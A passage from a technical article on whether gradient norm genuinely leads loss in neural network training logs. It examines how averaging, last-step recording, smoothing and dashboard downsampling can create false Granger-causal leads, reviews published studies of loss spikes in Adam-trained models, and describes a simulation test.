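Last-step metrics can hide a real lead even when they create no false one. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, analyzed a model of brain signals in which one signal influences another after a delay. Once the sampling interval exceeded the delay, Granger causality in the sampled data decayed exponentially. But at some intervals the link was almost impossible to detect, and in some cases a longer interval made it easier to find. Their model runs in continuous time, so its numbers do not apply to training steps, but sampling too rarely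 can also hide a real lead between training metrics.

Comparing averaged and last-step values from the same run is therefore useful. A lead that appears only in the averages could come from the mechanism in this model, or it could be a real lead that the last-step values are too sparse to show.

### What to estimate from a real run

To find out whether this mechanism could explain a lead in a particular log, a researcher needs a stretch of the run in which the program recorded every step. After removing the trend, the researcher can estimate:

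- the persistence of each metric, $a$ and $b$, by regressing it on its own previous value
- the same-step coupling, $r$, as the correlation between the residuals of those two regressions
- the number of lags that each metric needs before its residuals look like white noise.

These values, together with the logging interval and the number of rows, give the $F$ statistic that averaging alone would produce. If the observed $F$ is much larger, or the coefficient has the opposite sign, something other than averaging must be contributing.

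The estimate of $b$ needs care because small changes in $b$ can change the predicted $F$ a lot. At 100 steps per row, with $a = 0$, $r = 0.8$ and 200 rows, the predicted $F$ is 0.6 if $b$ is 0.9, 2.8 if it is 0.95 and 28 if it is 0.99. With 200 logged steps, an estimate near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a short stretch may not be enough to tell whether averaging could explain the lead.

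The model also assumes that the shocks that couple the metrics persist in loss, which may not be true of most training runs. If batch difficulty lasts only one step and the persistence of loss comes from the slow state, the earlier model of those two effects describes the run better.

The autocorrelations of loss (its correlations with its own earlier values) can help distinguish the two models. In the model used here, with $b = 0.9$, loss has a correlation of 0.90 with its value one step earlier and 0.81 with its value two steps earlier. If loss is instead the sum of a slow state with a persistence of 0.95 and batch difficulty of equal variance, the correlations are 0.48 and 0.45. The first is already low because batch difficulty affects only one step, but the correlations then fall slowly because the state persists.

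Shared shocks could persist if a long stretch of hard data raised both metrics at many consecutive steps. However, this would tend to make the metrics similarly persistent, and the false lead disappears when $a = b$. A batch that damages the model is closer to the worked example, because it could raise loss for many steps while gradient norm quickly returns to normal. But if a large gradient caused the damage, part of the lead is real. So even if the estimates of $a$, $b$ and $r$ fully account for the observed $F$, averaging is only a possible explanation for the lead, and a real influence could still be present.

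## What happens when two metrics are recorded by different rules?

If a log averages loss over each interval but takes gradient norm from the final step only, gradient norm can appear to lead loss even when the two metrics move identically at every step. The final-step value is more recent than the average, so it predicts the next row better. Some widely used training tools appear to log the two metrics this way, and the log usually doesn't show which rule applies to which column.

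### An average beside a last-step value

Suppose that loss and gradient norm, measured as deviations from trend and suitably rescaled, are the same series:

$$x_t = 0.9\,x_{t-1} + u_t ,$$

where the innovations $u_t$ have variance 1. Each row covers ten steps. The program averages the loss and records gradient norm at the last step.

This is the same loss as in the previous section's worked example. Its ten-step total has a variance of 382.96, and each averaged loss explains 27.5 percent of the variance in the next one.

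Now add the last-step gradient norm, $x_T$, where $T$ is the final step of the row. The best forecast of the series $j$ steps later is $0.9^j x_T$, so the best forecast of the next loss total is

$$x_T\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{10}) = 5.862\,x_T .$$

The variance of $x_T$ is 5.263, so this forecast has a variance of $5.862^2 \times 5.263 = 180.9$, which is 47.2 percent of 382.96. Past loss adds nothing more, so its coefficient falls to zero. With 200 rows, the $F$ statistic for gradient norm leading loss is about 74, far above the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level.

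In the other direction, averaged loss does not lead the last-step gradient norm. The next last-step gradient norm is $0.9^{10} x_T$ plus shocks that come after step $T$. Its own previous value explains 12.2 percent of its variance, and adding past averaged loss doesn't improve the prediction. The test therefore gives a strong, positive, one-way lead from gradient norm to loss, even though the underlying metrics are identical.

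The program averages loss over a ten-step window but records gradient norm at the last step. The window's midpoint is 4.5 steps before that step, so each row pairs an older loss with a newer gradient norm. If the program averaged gradient norm and recorded loss at the last step, loss would appear to lead instead. If it used the same rule for both, neither would appear to lead.

More lags of loss hardly help. The entire past of averaged loss explains 28.8 percent of the next value, still far below 47.2 percent.

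Real metrics are not exact copies of each other. If both have a persistence of 0.9 and their innovations have a correlation of 0.8, adding gradient norm raises the explained share of the variance in loss to 35.9 percent, and $F$ is about 26. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 29.9 percent and $F$ is about 7. In both cases, adding loss does not improve the prediction of gradient norm. Averaging both metrics would create no false lead here, because they are equally persistent.

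The table returns to the exact copy and varies the logging interval.

| Steps per row | Explained by past averaged loss | Explained after adding last-step gradient norm | $F$ with 200 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 77.0% | 33 |
| 5 | 50.3% | 63.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 27.5% | 47.2% | 74 |
| 20 | 9.8% | 28.2% | 50 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 10.4% | 20 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 9 |

At long intervals, the share explained by gradient norm roughly halves each time the interval doubles. When the program averages both metrics, a false lead shrinks by about a factor of four with each doubling. Long intervals therefore protect less against false leads when the rules differ. With a persistence of 0.99, $F$ is still about 24 at 500 steps per row.

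Mixing the rules can produce a weaker false link than averaging both metrics. In the previous section's worked example, where gradient norm was white noise, averaging both metrics over ten steps gave an $F$ of about 19. If gradient norm is instead recorded only at the last step, while the other metric is still averaged, $F$ is about 14, because the recorded gradient norm then reflects only one of the ten shocks.

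### When the lead runs both ways

Batch difficulty changes the results because it makes a last-step value noisy. Suppose loss is the sum of a slow state with a persistence of 0.95 and the difficulty of the current batch, with equal variances, and gradient norm is again an exact copy of loss. With ten steps per row, adding the previous row's last-step gradient norm to a prediction of averaged loss from its own previous value raises the share of variance explained from 41.4 to 44.5 percent. Adding the previous row's averaged loss to the same kind of prediction for last-step gradient norm raises the share from 9.0 to 13.0 percent. With 200 rows, the $F$ statistics for these two additions are about 11 and 9.

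The last-step value is more recent, but the average measures the slow state more cleanly because differences in difficulty among the ten batches partly cancel. Each column therefore contains information that the other lacks. A researcher could mistake the result for feedback between loss and gradient norm, although the log contains only one series recorded in two ways.

As when the program averages both metrics, there is no false lead without persistence, even if the rows mix means, maxima and last values.

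### What training tools write

Hugging Face's Trainer is a ready-made training program for models in its Transformers library. A typical row from its log, posted in the Hugging Face forum thread *How can I get the trainer to log steps in dictionary?*, lists a loss of 9.366 and a gradient norm of 8.703 but not how many steps each number covers.

Hugging Face's *Trainer features* says that the program writes a row every `logging_steps` updates but doesn't explain how it combines the values from those updates into one number. Two forum threads give conflicting answers for the loss. In *[trainer] 'train_loss' different from 'loss'*, a user citing the source code says each logged loss is the mean since the previous row. In *Is the reported loss averaged over logging steps*, the user sgugger replies that it is the mean since the beginning of training.

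The explanation that cites the code is more convincing. Owen, who asked the question in the other thread, had noticed the loss drop suddenly at the start of a new epoch. A mean over all of training would hardly jump late in a run, because each new stretch is a small part of the total. An interval mean could drop suddenly if the model had partly memorized the examples.

Gradient norm is probably recorded from the last step only. Hugging Face's *Trainer* reference page for version 5.12 describes a function that returns the loss on the current batch, so the program needs a running total to report an average. It would need another running total to average gradient norm, and without one, each row contains only the latest value. If Trainer does this, a log with ten steps per row has the same combination as the first example above. The code can change between versions, so it is worth checking the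 version that produced the log. Training twice for 20 steps with the same seed, once with a row every step and once with a row every ten, would show which rule applies to each metric.

Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for training large language models, also averages loss between console lines. An older version of the code adds up the loss over the steps since the last line and divides by the number of steps. Other outputs from the same run may not be averaged. By default, AMD's training framework, Primus, writes Megatron metrics to TensorBoard (a program that displays training logs) at every step, according to AMD's *Logging and experiment tracking*. A researcher who took loss from an averaged console log and gradient norm from a file with a row for every step could create a mismatch that neither log has on its own.

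The loss for a single step can also be calculated by different rules. *async log allreduce* is a code change for MindSpeed, which adapts Megatron to Huawei's chips. Its newer reporting method averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, while the older method averages over microbatches, which are smaller pieces of the batch. If one microbatch has 100 tokens with a loss of 4 and another has 900 tokens with a loss of 2, the newer method gives 2.2 and the older one gives 3. The gradient norm is computed from the loss that the program differentiated, so the logged loss may weight the same examples differently than the gradient norm does.

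A user of PyTorch Lightning, another training library, expected the logged training loss to be a mean because the logging function's default reduction is a mean. But according to the user's bug report, copied on Lightrun as *Logger connector callback metrics only contains the last step*, the value came from the last batch. One user's report is weak evidence of how current versions behave, but it shows why the name of a default setting is not enough to identify the rule.

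The rule may also change when developers update a tool. Mashiro's code change to MMEngine, a training library used mainly for computer vision, is titled *fix log processor to log average time and grad norm*. The title implies that earlier versions did not average gradient norm as intended. After the change, gradient norm would look steadier and more persistent in the log even if training had not changed, so combining logs from before and after could create an apparent break in the metric.

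| Tool and output | Metric | Rule | Interval | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Trainer | Loss | Mean since the previous row, according to the user who cites the code | Set by `logging_steps`; 50 in the documentation's example | Forum answer gives none |
| Hugging Face Trainer | Gradient norm | Probably the last step | Same as loss | Inferred from 5.12 reference |
| Megatron-LM, console | Loss | Mean since the previous line | Set by the user | Older code |
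| Primus, TensorBoard | Megatron metrics | One write per step by default | 1 | Documentation gives none |
| PyTorch Lightning, callback metrics | Loss | Last batch, according to a bug report | Varies | Report gives none |
| MMEngine | Gradient norm | Average | Set by the user | After change 292 |

### Running means that start again

Some programs show a running mean, which covers every step since a fixed starting point. The progress bar in Keras, a library for building neural networks, normally shows the mean loss since the start of the current epoch.

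A running mean of a falling loss is higher than the current loss. If loss falls by 0.0001 per step, the running mean is about 0.25 too high after 5,000 steps. When the running mean resets, the displayed loss suddenly drops by about 0.25, although the model has changed very little. A gradient norm recorded only at the last step doesn't show this drop. Any gradual fall in gradient norm during the epoch would therefore seem to come before a sudden fall in loss.

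A restart can also distort a mean meant to cover the whole run. The user who asked about `train_loss` had trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for 50 epochs. The loss was about 6.5 in the last rows of the log, but 0.0084 in the final summary. The forum answer suggests that the user resumed training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and that the program restored the step count but not the sum of the losses, so it divided a small sum by a large count.

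The numbers in the summary fit this explanation. At the reported 566 steps per second, the 751-second run would have had about 425,000 steps. A mean loss of 0.0084 over that many steps gives a total loss of about 3,600, which only about 550 steps at a loss of 6.5 would produce. The program had probably run those 550 steps since the restart, at a little over a second each, which is far more plausible for GPT-2 than 566 steps per second.

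### Smoothing one curve

TensorBoard and Weights & Biases, another service for displaying training logs, let users smooth a curve with an exponential moving average. Each smoothed value combines the previous smoothed value with the new measurement. With a smoothing factor of 0.9,

$$\tilde L_t = 0.9\,\tilde L_{t-1} + 0.1\,L_t .$$

If loss rises by 1 and stays there for five steps, the smoothed loss rises gradually and is up only 0.41 by the fifth. An unsmoothed gradient norm that responds to the same batches reaches its full height at the first step, so on a chart it seems to rise before loss does.

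The cross-correlation, which compares one series with earlier and later values of the other, also becomes one-sided. Suppose that loss and gradient norm are white noise with a same-step correlation of 0.8, and that the researcher smooths only loss. For a smoothing factor of $\beta$ and a same-step correlation of $r$, the correlation between smoothed loss and the gradient norm $h$ steps earlier is

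$$r\,\beta^h\sqrt{1-\beta^2} .$$

The correlation between smoothed loss and gradient norm is 0.35 at the same step, 0.31 when the gradient norm is from one step earlier, and 0.12 when it is from ten steps earlier. Smoothed loss has no correlation with any later gradient norm. A plot of these values would look like clear evidence that gradient norm leads smoothed loss.

A Granger test on every step finds no link from gradient norm to smoothed loss. The previous smoothed loss already contains all the past losses that affect the next smoothed value. The only new part is $0.1 L_t$, which past gradient norm can't predict because both original metrics are white noise. The test also finds no link if the researcher keeps only every tenth smoothed value, since all the new losses still come after the previous row.

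If the original metrics are persistent, the number of lags matters. Suppose that both have a persistence of 0.9 and that their innovations have a correlation of 0.8. In a test on every step with one lag, past gradient norm explains 29 percent of the variance that past smoothed loss leaves unexplained. With two lags, it explains none. We can recover the original loss at the previous step from two successive smoothed values:

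$$L_{t-1} = \frac{\tilde L_{t-1} - 0.9\,\tilde L_{t-2}}{0.1} .$$

Gradient norm was a proxy for this value when the regression had only one lag. The recovery works only if the log contains every step. If a program logs only some steps, part of the false lead may remain no matter how many lags the regression includes, as in the earlier example of a loss with two-step dynamics.

### Charts that leave out steps

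Dashboards may also draw only some of the points in a long run so the chart loads quickly. If the dashboard keeps the same steps for both metrics, the result is an ordinary last-step log, though the gaps between rows may vary. If they do, a lag of one row covers a different number of steps in different parts of the run.

The problem is more serious when the two metrics are recorded at different steps. Suppose again that loss and gradient norm are exact copies with a persistence of 0.9 and that one value of each is kept from every ten steps, but each recorded gradient norm comes three steps after the loss in the same row. Past loss alone explains 12.2 percent of the variance in the next recorded loss. Adding past gradient norm raises this to 22.9 percent, because it is three steps closer to the loss being predicted. With 200 rows, $F$ is about 27, while past loss still adds nothing to the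 forecast of gradient norm.

Matching rows by their position in the exported files, rather than by step number, could make one metric falsely appear to lead the other. A three-step difference would be invisible on a chart of a 100,000-step run.

### Means and maxima in published training records

Different rules often make sense for display. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026), which compares architectures for small Greek and English language models, plots loss as means over 10,000 updates and gradient norm as the maximum within each bin. The means make the decline in loss easier to see despite the variation between batches, and the maxima preserve spikes that last only one update.

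The same choices make the figure unsuitable for finding out which metric moves first. Kirouane flagged 4,089 gradient spikes in about 11.6 million updates across all 32 runs, or about one every 2,800 updates. A norm counted as a spike if it was more than five times the median of the previous 100. If the gradient bins also covered 10,000 updates, each would contain three or four spikes on average, so its maximum would often come from a spike. But if loss rose by 5 during one of those updates, its 10,000-update mean would rise by only 0.0005. The figure could therefore show many gradient spikes and no loss spikes even if every gradient spike came with a loss spike.

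Each run would also have only about 37 points, and the order of events inside each bin would be lost, so we couldn't tell whether a maximum came from the first update in the bin or the last.

A maximum also depends on how many steps it covers. For independent values from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 values and 3.9 for 10,000, while the expected mean is zero for both. Wider bins would raise the gradient curve without any change in training. This matters when comparing figures from different papers, or when the last bin of a run is shorter than the others.

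These limits apply to the figure, not to the original data. Kirouane's runs used a fixed version of TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library, and logged one loss and one gradient norm for every update. Anyone with these logs could apply the same rule to both metrics, but Kirouane did not release them. *The Order Is The Message* comes with public code, training configurations and random seeds, so a researcher could rerun its experiments and record both metrics at every step.

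Kirouane recorded gradient norm before clipping. After warmup, the norm exceeded the clipping limit of 1 in 98.7 to 99.99 percent of updates, depending on the run, and median norms ranged from 2.6 to 3.6. A log of the norm after clipping would be almost flat, so it could hardly show a lead. Clipping also gave nearly every gradient the same length before it reached the optimizer, so a lead in the unclipped norm would be hard to explain by larger gradients producing larger updates.

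## Do published claims that gradient norm leads loss hold up?

The published claims hold up only for leads of about ten steps or fewer. The strongest evidence concerns the size of a gradient relative to the optimizer's record of past gradients, rather than gradient norm itself. Nearly all of the evidence is about spikes (sudden jumps), not the ordinary ups and downs of a log.

No published study appears to run a Granger test on a training log and check whether shared batches or the logging interval produced the result. The studies below instead use event counts, a model of spike odds and stability theory. To judge them, we need to know how often the researchers recorded each metric, what they counted as an event, whether a shared batch could explain why gradient norm moved before loss, and whether gradient norm could actually affect later loss through the parameter update.

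### Gradient spikes and loss bumps in small models

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *SPAM* that gradient spikes typically occur before small bumps in the loss and may trigger them. They tracked gradients over the first 1,000 steps of training for several small language models. For three runs, they list the steps where the loss bumped and, for every fifth layer, the steps where the gradient spiked. "Layer" here probably means a single block of weights, since the numbering reaches 55 and the LLaMA model they used has only eight layers in the usual sense.

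Matching each spike to the nearest bump gives these counts:

| Run | Steps with a loss bump | Spikes before | Spikes at the same step | Spikes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-60M on C4 | 198 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| LLaMA-60M on SlimPajama | 207, 328, 394 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Pythia-70M on C4 | 358, 578 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 6 bumps | 37 | 19 | 13 |

Of the 69 spikes, 37 came before a bump, 27 of them by one step and none by more than seven. But layers that spike together are not independent evidence, so counting bumps is fairer. The first spike came one, two or seven steps before five of the six bumps, and at the same step as the other. Six bumps is a very small sample, and taking the earliest spike among many layers makes spikes more likely to appear to come first.

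The count also depends on how the steps are numbered. If the gradient record started at step 0 and the loss record at step 1, every gradient spike would appear one step too early. Correcting this would leave 10 spikes before a bump, 27 at the same step and 32 after. Nothing suggests that Huang and colleagues made this mistake, but the numbering needs to be checked when a result depends on a single step.

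The paper counts a spike when the size of a gradient value is more than 50 times its average size over all the recorded steps. The average includes later steps, so nobody could calculate this ratio during training. The ratio also applies to single values in the gradient vector, not to the gradient norm. A value that is nonzero at only 10 of 1,000 steps, and equally large at each, has a ratio of 100 at those steps and counts as a spike every time. That could easily happen in the input embedding layer, where a rare token has a gradient only when it is in the batch. This layer had almost 12 million spikes in one of the LLaMA runs.

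Huang and colleagues mark loss bumps by circling points on a plot and do not give a numerical rule. Suppose loss and gradients both start rising at step 196, and loss peaks at step 198. If we date the bump by its peak but count every step at which a gradient is above the threshold, the gradient seems to lead by two steps, again because the two metrics are recorded by different rules.

A shared batch could explain the 19 spikes that occurred at the same step as a bump. It cannot explain a true one-step lead if the data are well shuffled, because the next loss comes from a new batch. Such a lead could still arise if the update from a hard batch damaged the model, or if a slow change in the model affected the gradient before the loss.

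### How far one large gradient moves a parameter

The real path through Adam is easy to calculate for one parameter. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$, and moves the parameter by the learning rate $\eta$ times $m/\sqrt{v}$. With common settings, each step adds 0.1 of the new gradient to $m$ and 0.001 of its square to $v$. If a gradient $g$ is far larger than all the earlier ones, the first update has size

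$$\eta\,\frac{0.1\,|g|}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.2\,\eta ,$$

no matter how large $g$ is. If the following gradients are small, $m$ falls by 10 percent per step while $v$ hardly changes. The parameter therefore keeps moving in the same direction, by $2.8\,\eta$, then $2.6\,\eta$, and so on, for a total of about $32\,\eta$. Roughly half of this movement happens in the first seven steps. For comparison, a perfectly steady gradient moves the parameter by $\eta$ per step.

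A large gradient could therefore raise the loss at the next step or over the next several steps, which fits the leads in the table. Huang and colleagues also tested whether spikes matter by setting the spiked gradient values to zero during training, and the final LLaMA-60M model predicted text better. This evidence is useful because it comes from an intervention, but a better final model does not show that the spikes caused the bumps in the loss.

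The SPAM paper's optimizer, also called SPAM, lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 34.09 with Adam to 30.46. It limits spiked gradients but also resets Adam's running averages every 500 steps, so the improvement can't be attributed to limiting spikes alone. All six bumps happened while the learning rate was still rising, and the order of events could be different later in training.

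### Does gradient norm warn of a spike in a large run?

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives more direct evidence about gradient norm. The K2 Team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, analyzed the loss at each step and the gradient norm before clipping from the pretraining of a 375-billion-parameter language model. The pretraining had two phases, of 210,000 and 240,000 steps.

To define a loss spike, they used a score from their earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025). It measures how far the loss is above its recent median, in units of its typical fluctuation:

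$$z_t = \frac{L_t - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} .$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Both medians come from a trailing window covering 1 percent of training. A spike starts when $z$ exceeds 5 and ends once $z$ has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89 gave a $z$ of about 15, so a loss only about 0.06 above the baseline would have reached the threshold.

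The K2 Team then modeled the odds that a spike would start at a given step, using gradient norm over the preceding steps. A one-standard-deviation rise in log gradient norm during the last ten steps multiplied the odds by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Gradient norm from 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable in either phase.

The model adjusted for the time since the run's last spike or restart and for the number of recent spikes. Spikes can cluster, so without these controls, a gradient norm that stays high after one spike could seem to predict the next. Restarts cause a similar problem because the team usually resumed training from a checkpoint saved shortly before the spike, and the new attempt could spike again.

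Even if the lead is real, a high gradient norm would be a poor warning of a loss spike. On the path that led to the final model, the first phase had 83 spikes in 210,000 steps, or about one every 2,500 steps. A gradient norm two standard deviations above normal would raise the chance of a spike at a given step to only about one in 700.

The K2 Team are also cautious about the lead. They write that the rise in gradient norm "may be part of the spike itself" and do not treat it as an independent warning. Using a threshold to date the start of a spike could create such a lead. Suppose that loss is 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 6 typical fluctuations above its baseline at five consecutive steps, and that gradient norm rises by the same number of its own fluctuations. Loss crosses the threshold at the fifth step, so the spike is dated to that step, although gradient norm has already been rising for four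 steps. Gradient norm's average over the preceding ten steps is therefore one fluctuation above normal, and it appears to lead loss even though the two rose together.

The listed controls do not include past loss, which a Granger test would require. Including it would help rule out a slow rise in loss before the spikes as an explanation for the result. Half of the spikes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer, so many probably rose too quickly for this to matter much. But a slow rise before some of the spikes could still contribute to the result.

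The controls also leave out batch content. A shared batch could create a lead here only in combination with a slow rise or similar neighboring batches. Repeated text caused many of the gradient spikes in OLMo 2, but we cannot tell from the K2-Horizon odds whether text did the same here. The team's replays of some stretches are more direct evidence on that question.

The real path from gradient to loss through the update was probably weaker in this run than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The K2 Team set Adam to add 0.05 of each squared gradient to $v$ instead of 0.001. The same isolated gradient then causes a first update of about $0.45\,\eta$ and a total movement of about $5.8\,\eta$, compared with $3.2\,\eta$ and $32\,\eta$ in the earlier experiments. The K2 Team also clipped the gradient norm at 1. An unusual gradient no longer produces an unusually large update by itself, though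 many parameters moving together could still do damage.

### An optimizer statistic that leads loss

An older study found a much clearer lead, though not from gradient norm. Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. They compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of squared gradients, using the statistic

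$$\text{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left(g_t^2 / v_t\right)} ,$$

where the mean is over the parameters in one layer. A value near 1 means that Adam's record fits the current gradients. A much larger value means that the gradients have suddenly grown and Adam has not caught up.

In the patch embedding layer, which turns small pieces of an image into vectors, this statistic spiked 1 to 8 steps before 28 of 30 loss spikes. Wortsman and colleagues put the probability of a loss spike following by chance at 1 percent, so chance would account for fewer than one of the 30. Other layers did not show this relationship, but luck would not produce a result this strong even if the team had checked a hundred layers and picked the best.

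The count starts from loss spikes and works backward, so it does not measure how often the statistic spiked without a loss spike. That rate would matter if the statistic were used as an alarm, but leaving it out does not weaken the evidence about which spiked first.

Gradient norm itself may not have led loss. In an example from the same paper, the RMS statistic spiked first, then loss and gradients spiked together. The statistic can spike before the total gradient norm does because it compares one layer's gradient with its own past values, and that layer can be a small part of the whole gradient. If the patch embedding's gradient has length 0.01 and the whole gradient has length 1, a tenfold increase in that layer's gradient raises the total norm by only 0.5 percent.

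A shared batch is unlikely to explain this lead, because the loss 1 to 8 steps later comes from other batches. Loss spikes also became more common as batch size increased. Larger batches vary less in difficulty, so if batch difficulty caused most of the spikes, we would expect them to become less common.

There is also good evidence for a causal path through the update. Lowering $\beta_2$, the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each step, removed the spikes. So did dividing the learning rate by the RMS statistic whenever the statistic exceeded 1. This second fix acts directly on the quantity that led the loss, so its success would be hard to explain if the statistic were only an early symptom.

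However, lowering $\beta_2$ also lowers the maximum value of the statistic. Since $v_t$ includes at least a fraction $1-\beta_2$ of the current squared gradient, the statistic cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, which is about 32 when $\beta_2$ is 0.999 but only 4.5 when it is 0.95. A fixed threshold for an RMS spike is therefore not comparable between runs with different $\beta_2$.

### Why Adam's record can fall behind

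Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, describe how such a mismatch can build up. The preconditioner in the title is Adam's division of each update by $\sqrt{v}$. They divide a spike into stages:

1. Training goes well, and the gradients for some parameters become small.
2. Adam's average $v$ falls, so the same gradient now produces a larger update.
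3. The updates become large enough to overshoot, and the gradients start to grow.
4. Old, small gradients still dominate $v$, which keeps falling for a while. The overshooting gets worse and loss spikes.
5. The large gradients finally raise $v$, the updates shrink and loss recovers.

For the plain optimizer, with the same data at every step, the change in loss is approximately

$$L_{t+1}-L_t \approx -\eta\,G_t^2\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\right) ,$$

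where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss along the gradient. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and gradient norm is 2. With a curvature of 100, the next loss is 0.02 lower, but with a curvature of 300 it is 0.02 higher. Doubling gradient norm makes either change four times as large. Gradient norm can therefore have a real effect in both directions, and a regression with one coefficient for gradient norm would average them.

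In Adam, the curvature that affects whether updates overshoot is roughly $\lambda/\sqrt{v}$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss and $v$ is the running average of squared gradients. A fall in $v$ can therefore cause overshooting even if $\lambda$ stays the same. Bai and colleagues demonstrated this with the loss $\theta^2/2$, whose curvature is always 1. In one run, the updates became unstable at step 782, but $v$ kept falling until step 845.

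The gradient of $\theta^2/2$ is $\theta$, so gradient norm is always $\sqrt{2L}$. Each metric determines the other at the same step, so neither can lead. Both spike because $v$ has been falling for many steps. The match is not exact in real networks, but the mechanism is still real, and neither metric is its first sign.

The same order appeared in a small neural network. The largest curvature, adjusted for Adam, crossed the stability threshold at step 179. The loss spiked at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed the threshold. In a 187-million-parameter language model, gradient norms in some layers fell before a spike. So an early warning could be an unusually low gradient norm in part of the model rather than a high one for the whole model.

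Most of the experiments that tracked curvature used all the training data at every step, so varying batch difficulty cannot explain the order of events in them. The interventions also support the mechanism. Increasing the constant that Adam adds to $\sqrt{v}$ prevented the spike in the small network, and lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes less common in the 187-million-parameter model.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary training with random batches. The mathematical proof covers a loss with one parameter. In a language model with about 10 million parameters, Bai and colleagues matched all seven loss spikes with a predictor that takes the smallest of the values from the previous, current and next steps. Because the predictor needs the next step's value, it can describe a spike but can't forecast one.

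### These leads fit inside one row

Detecting any of these short leads requires a log of nearly every step. A lead of $h$ steps falls inside a single row of $m$ steps with probability $(m-h)/m$, if the events can happen anywhere in the row.

| Source | What comes first | Lead in steps | Same row, 50 steps per row | Same row, 100 steps per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Gradient spike in some layer | 1 to 7 | 86–98% | 93–99% |
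| Wortsman and colleagues | RMS spike in one layer | 1 to 8 | 84–98% | 92–99% |
| *K2-Horizon* | Raised gradient norm | 1 to 10 | 80–98% | 90–99% |
| Bai and colleagues, small network | Curvature above the threshold | 5 | 90% | 95% |

If each row of Huang and colleagues' log had covered 50 steps (1–50, 51–100, and so on), the first gradient spike would have shared a row with its loss bump in all six cases. The same is true for rows of 100 steps and even for rows of 10. A log that kept only the last step of each 50 would have missed every bump.

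Averaging can also hide the spikes, as in Kirouane's figure. If fluctuations at different steps are independent, a one-step loss spike with a $z$ score of 15 produces a $z$ score of only 1.5 in a 100-step mean.

A log with 50 or 100 steps per row therefore cannot confirm or refute these leads. If gradient norm leads loss by one row in such a log, the lead comes mostly from something else. A spike can start at any point in its row, so with 50 steps per row, on average only about 2 percent of the steps in the previous row are within ten steps of the spike's start. Most are in the range where *K2-Horizon* found no measurable signal.

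The slow fall in $v$ is an exception. When $\beta_2$ is 0.999 and gradients are close to zero, $\sqrt{v}$ takes about 1,400 steps to halve, or 14 rows of a log with 100 steps per row. A coarse log could show this buildup if it included $v$ for each layer, but not if it included only loss and total gradient norm. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, as in *K2-Horizon*, $\sqrt{v}$ can halve in 27 steps, so the buildup could also happen within a single row.

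## What can be tested on a coarse log that already exists?

With only a coarse log, a researcher can still check whether shared batches and the recording rule are enough to explain why one metric appears to lead another. The most direct way is to simulate metrics that move together without influencing each other, record them by the same rule as the real log, and see how large the $F$ statistic gets. Most alternatives need stronger assumptions, and some can make a false lead look more convincing.

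### Simulating a log with no influence

1. Find the logging interval and the recording rule for each metric.
2. Choose a step-level model in which loss and gradient norm share shocks but neither depends on the other's past. The earlier model with persistences $a$ and $b$ and same-step coupling $r$ is one choice.
3. Set $a$, $b$ and $r$ so that the simulated log matches the real one in two respects: how strongly each metric correlates with its own previous row, and how strongly the two metrics correlate within a row. Leave out the correlation between one metric and the other's previous row, because that is what the test is about.
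4. Simulate as many steps as the run had, and reduce them to rows by the actual recording rule.
5. Remove the trend, fit the regressions and calculate $F$ exactly as for the real log.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are 999 simulated $F$ values. Count those at least as large as the observed one, add 1 and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.
7. Do the same with other models that fit the log about equally well, including the model with a slow state and batch difficulty, and report the largest p-value.

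Step 3 works because even a coarse log contains some information about persistence. With 100 steps per row, neighboring rows of averaged loss have a correlation of 0.05 if $b$ is 0.9, 0.12 if it is 0.95 and 0.54 if it is 0.99. With 200 rows, the standard error is about 0.07 when the true correlation is small, so we can rule out 0.99 but can't distinguish 0.9 from 0.95.

In the earlier worked example, with $a = 0$, $b = 0.9$, $r = 0.8$ and 200 ten-step averages, about nine in ten simulated $F$ values would fall between 7 and 37. An observed $F$ of 25 would be unremarkable compared with these simulated values, even though it would be highly significant in the standard test.

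The simulation can also detect a real lead. Suppose there is no same-step coupling, but gradient norm affects loss one step later, as strongly as the shared shocks did in the example. The averaged log then gives an $F$ of about 40. If a coupling model were fitted to that log, nine in ten simulated values would fall between about 3 and 26, so the observed value would stand out. But this effect is unrealistically strong, since it accounts for 64 percent of the new variation in loss at each step. With 100 steps per row, even this lead gives an $F$ of only 0.9, compared with 0.6 for coupling alone, and the simulation can't distinguish the lead from coupling.

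A more formal version estimates the step-level model directly. *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (Tank, Fox and Shojaie, 2017) treats the unrecorded steps as missing data and estimates them with a Kalman filter while fitting the model. The method covers skipped steps and metrics logged at different intervals, but it would need to be adapted for a log that records averages.

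A small p-value means only that the chosen models don't explain the lead. Those models may leave out a changing learning rate, or a few large spikes that make $F$ vary more than it would with normally distributed shocks. There may still be a real influence when the p-value is large.

### Merging rows

A simpler check is to rerun the test at twice and four times the original logging interval. In an averaged log, this means averaging neighboring rows in groups of two and then four. In a last-step log, it means keeping every second row and then every fourth.

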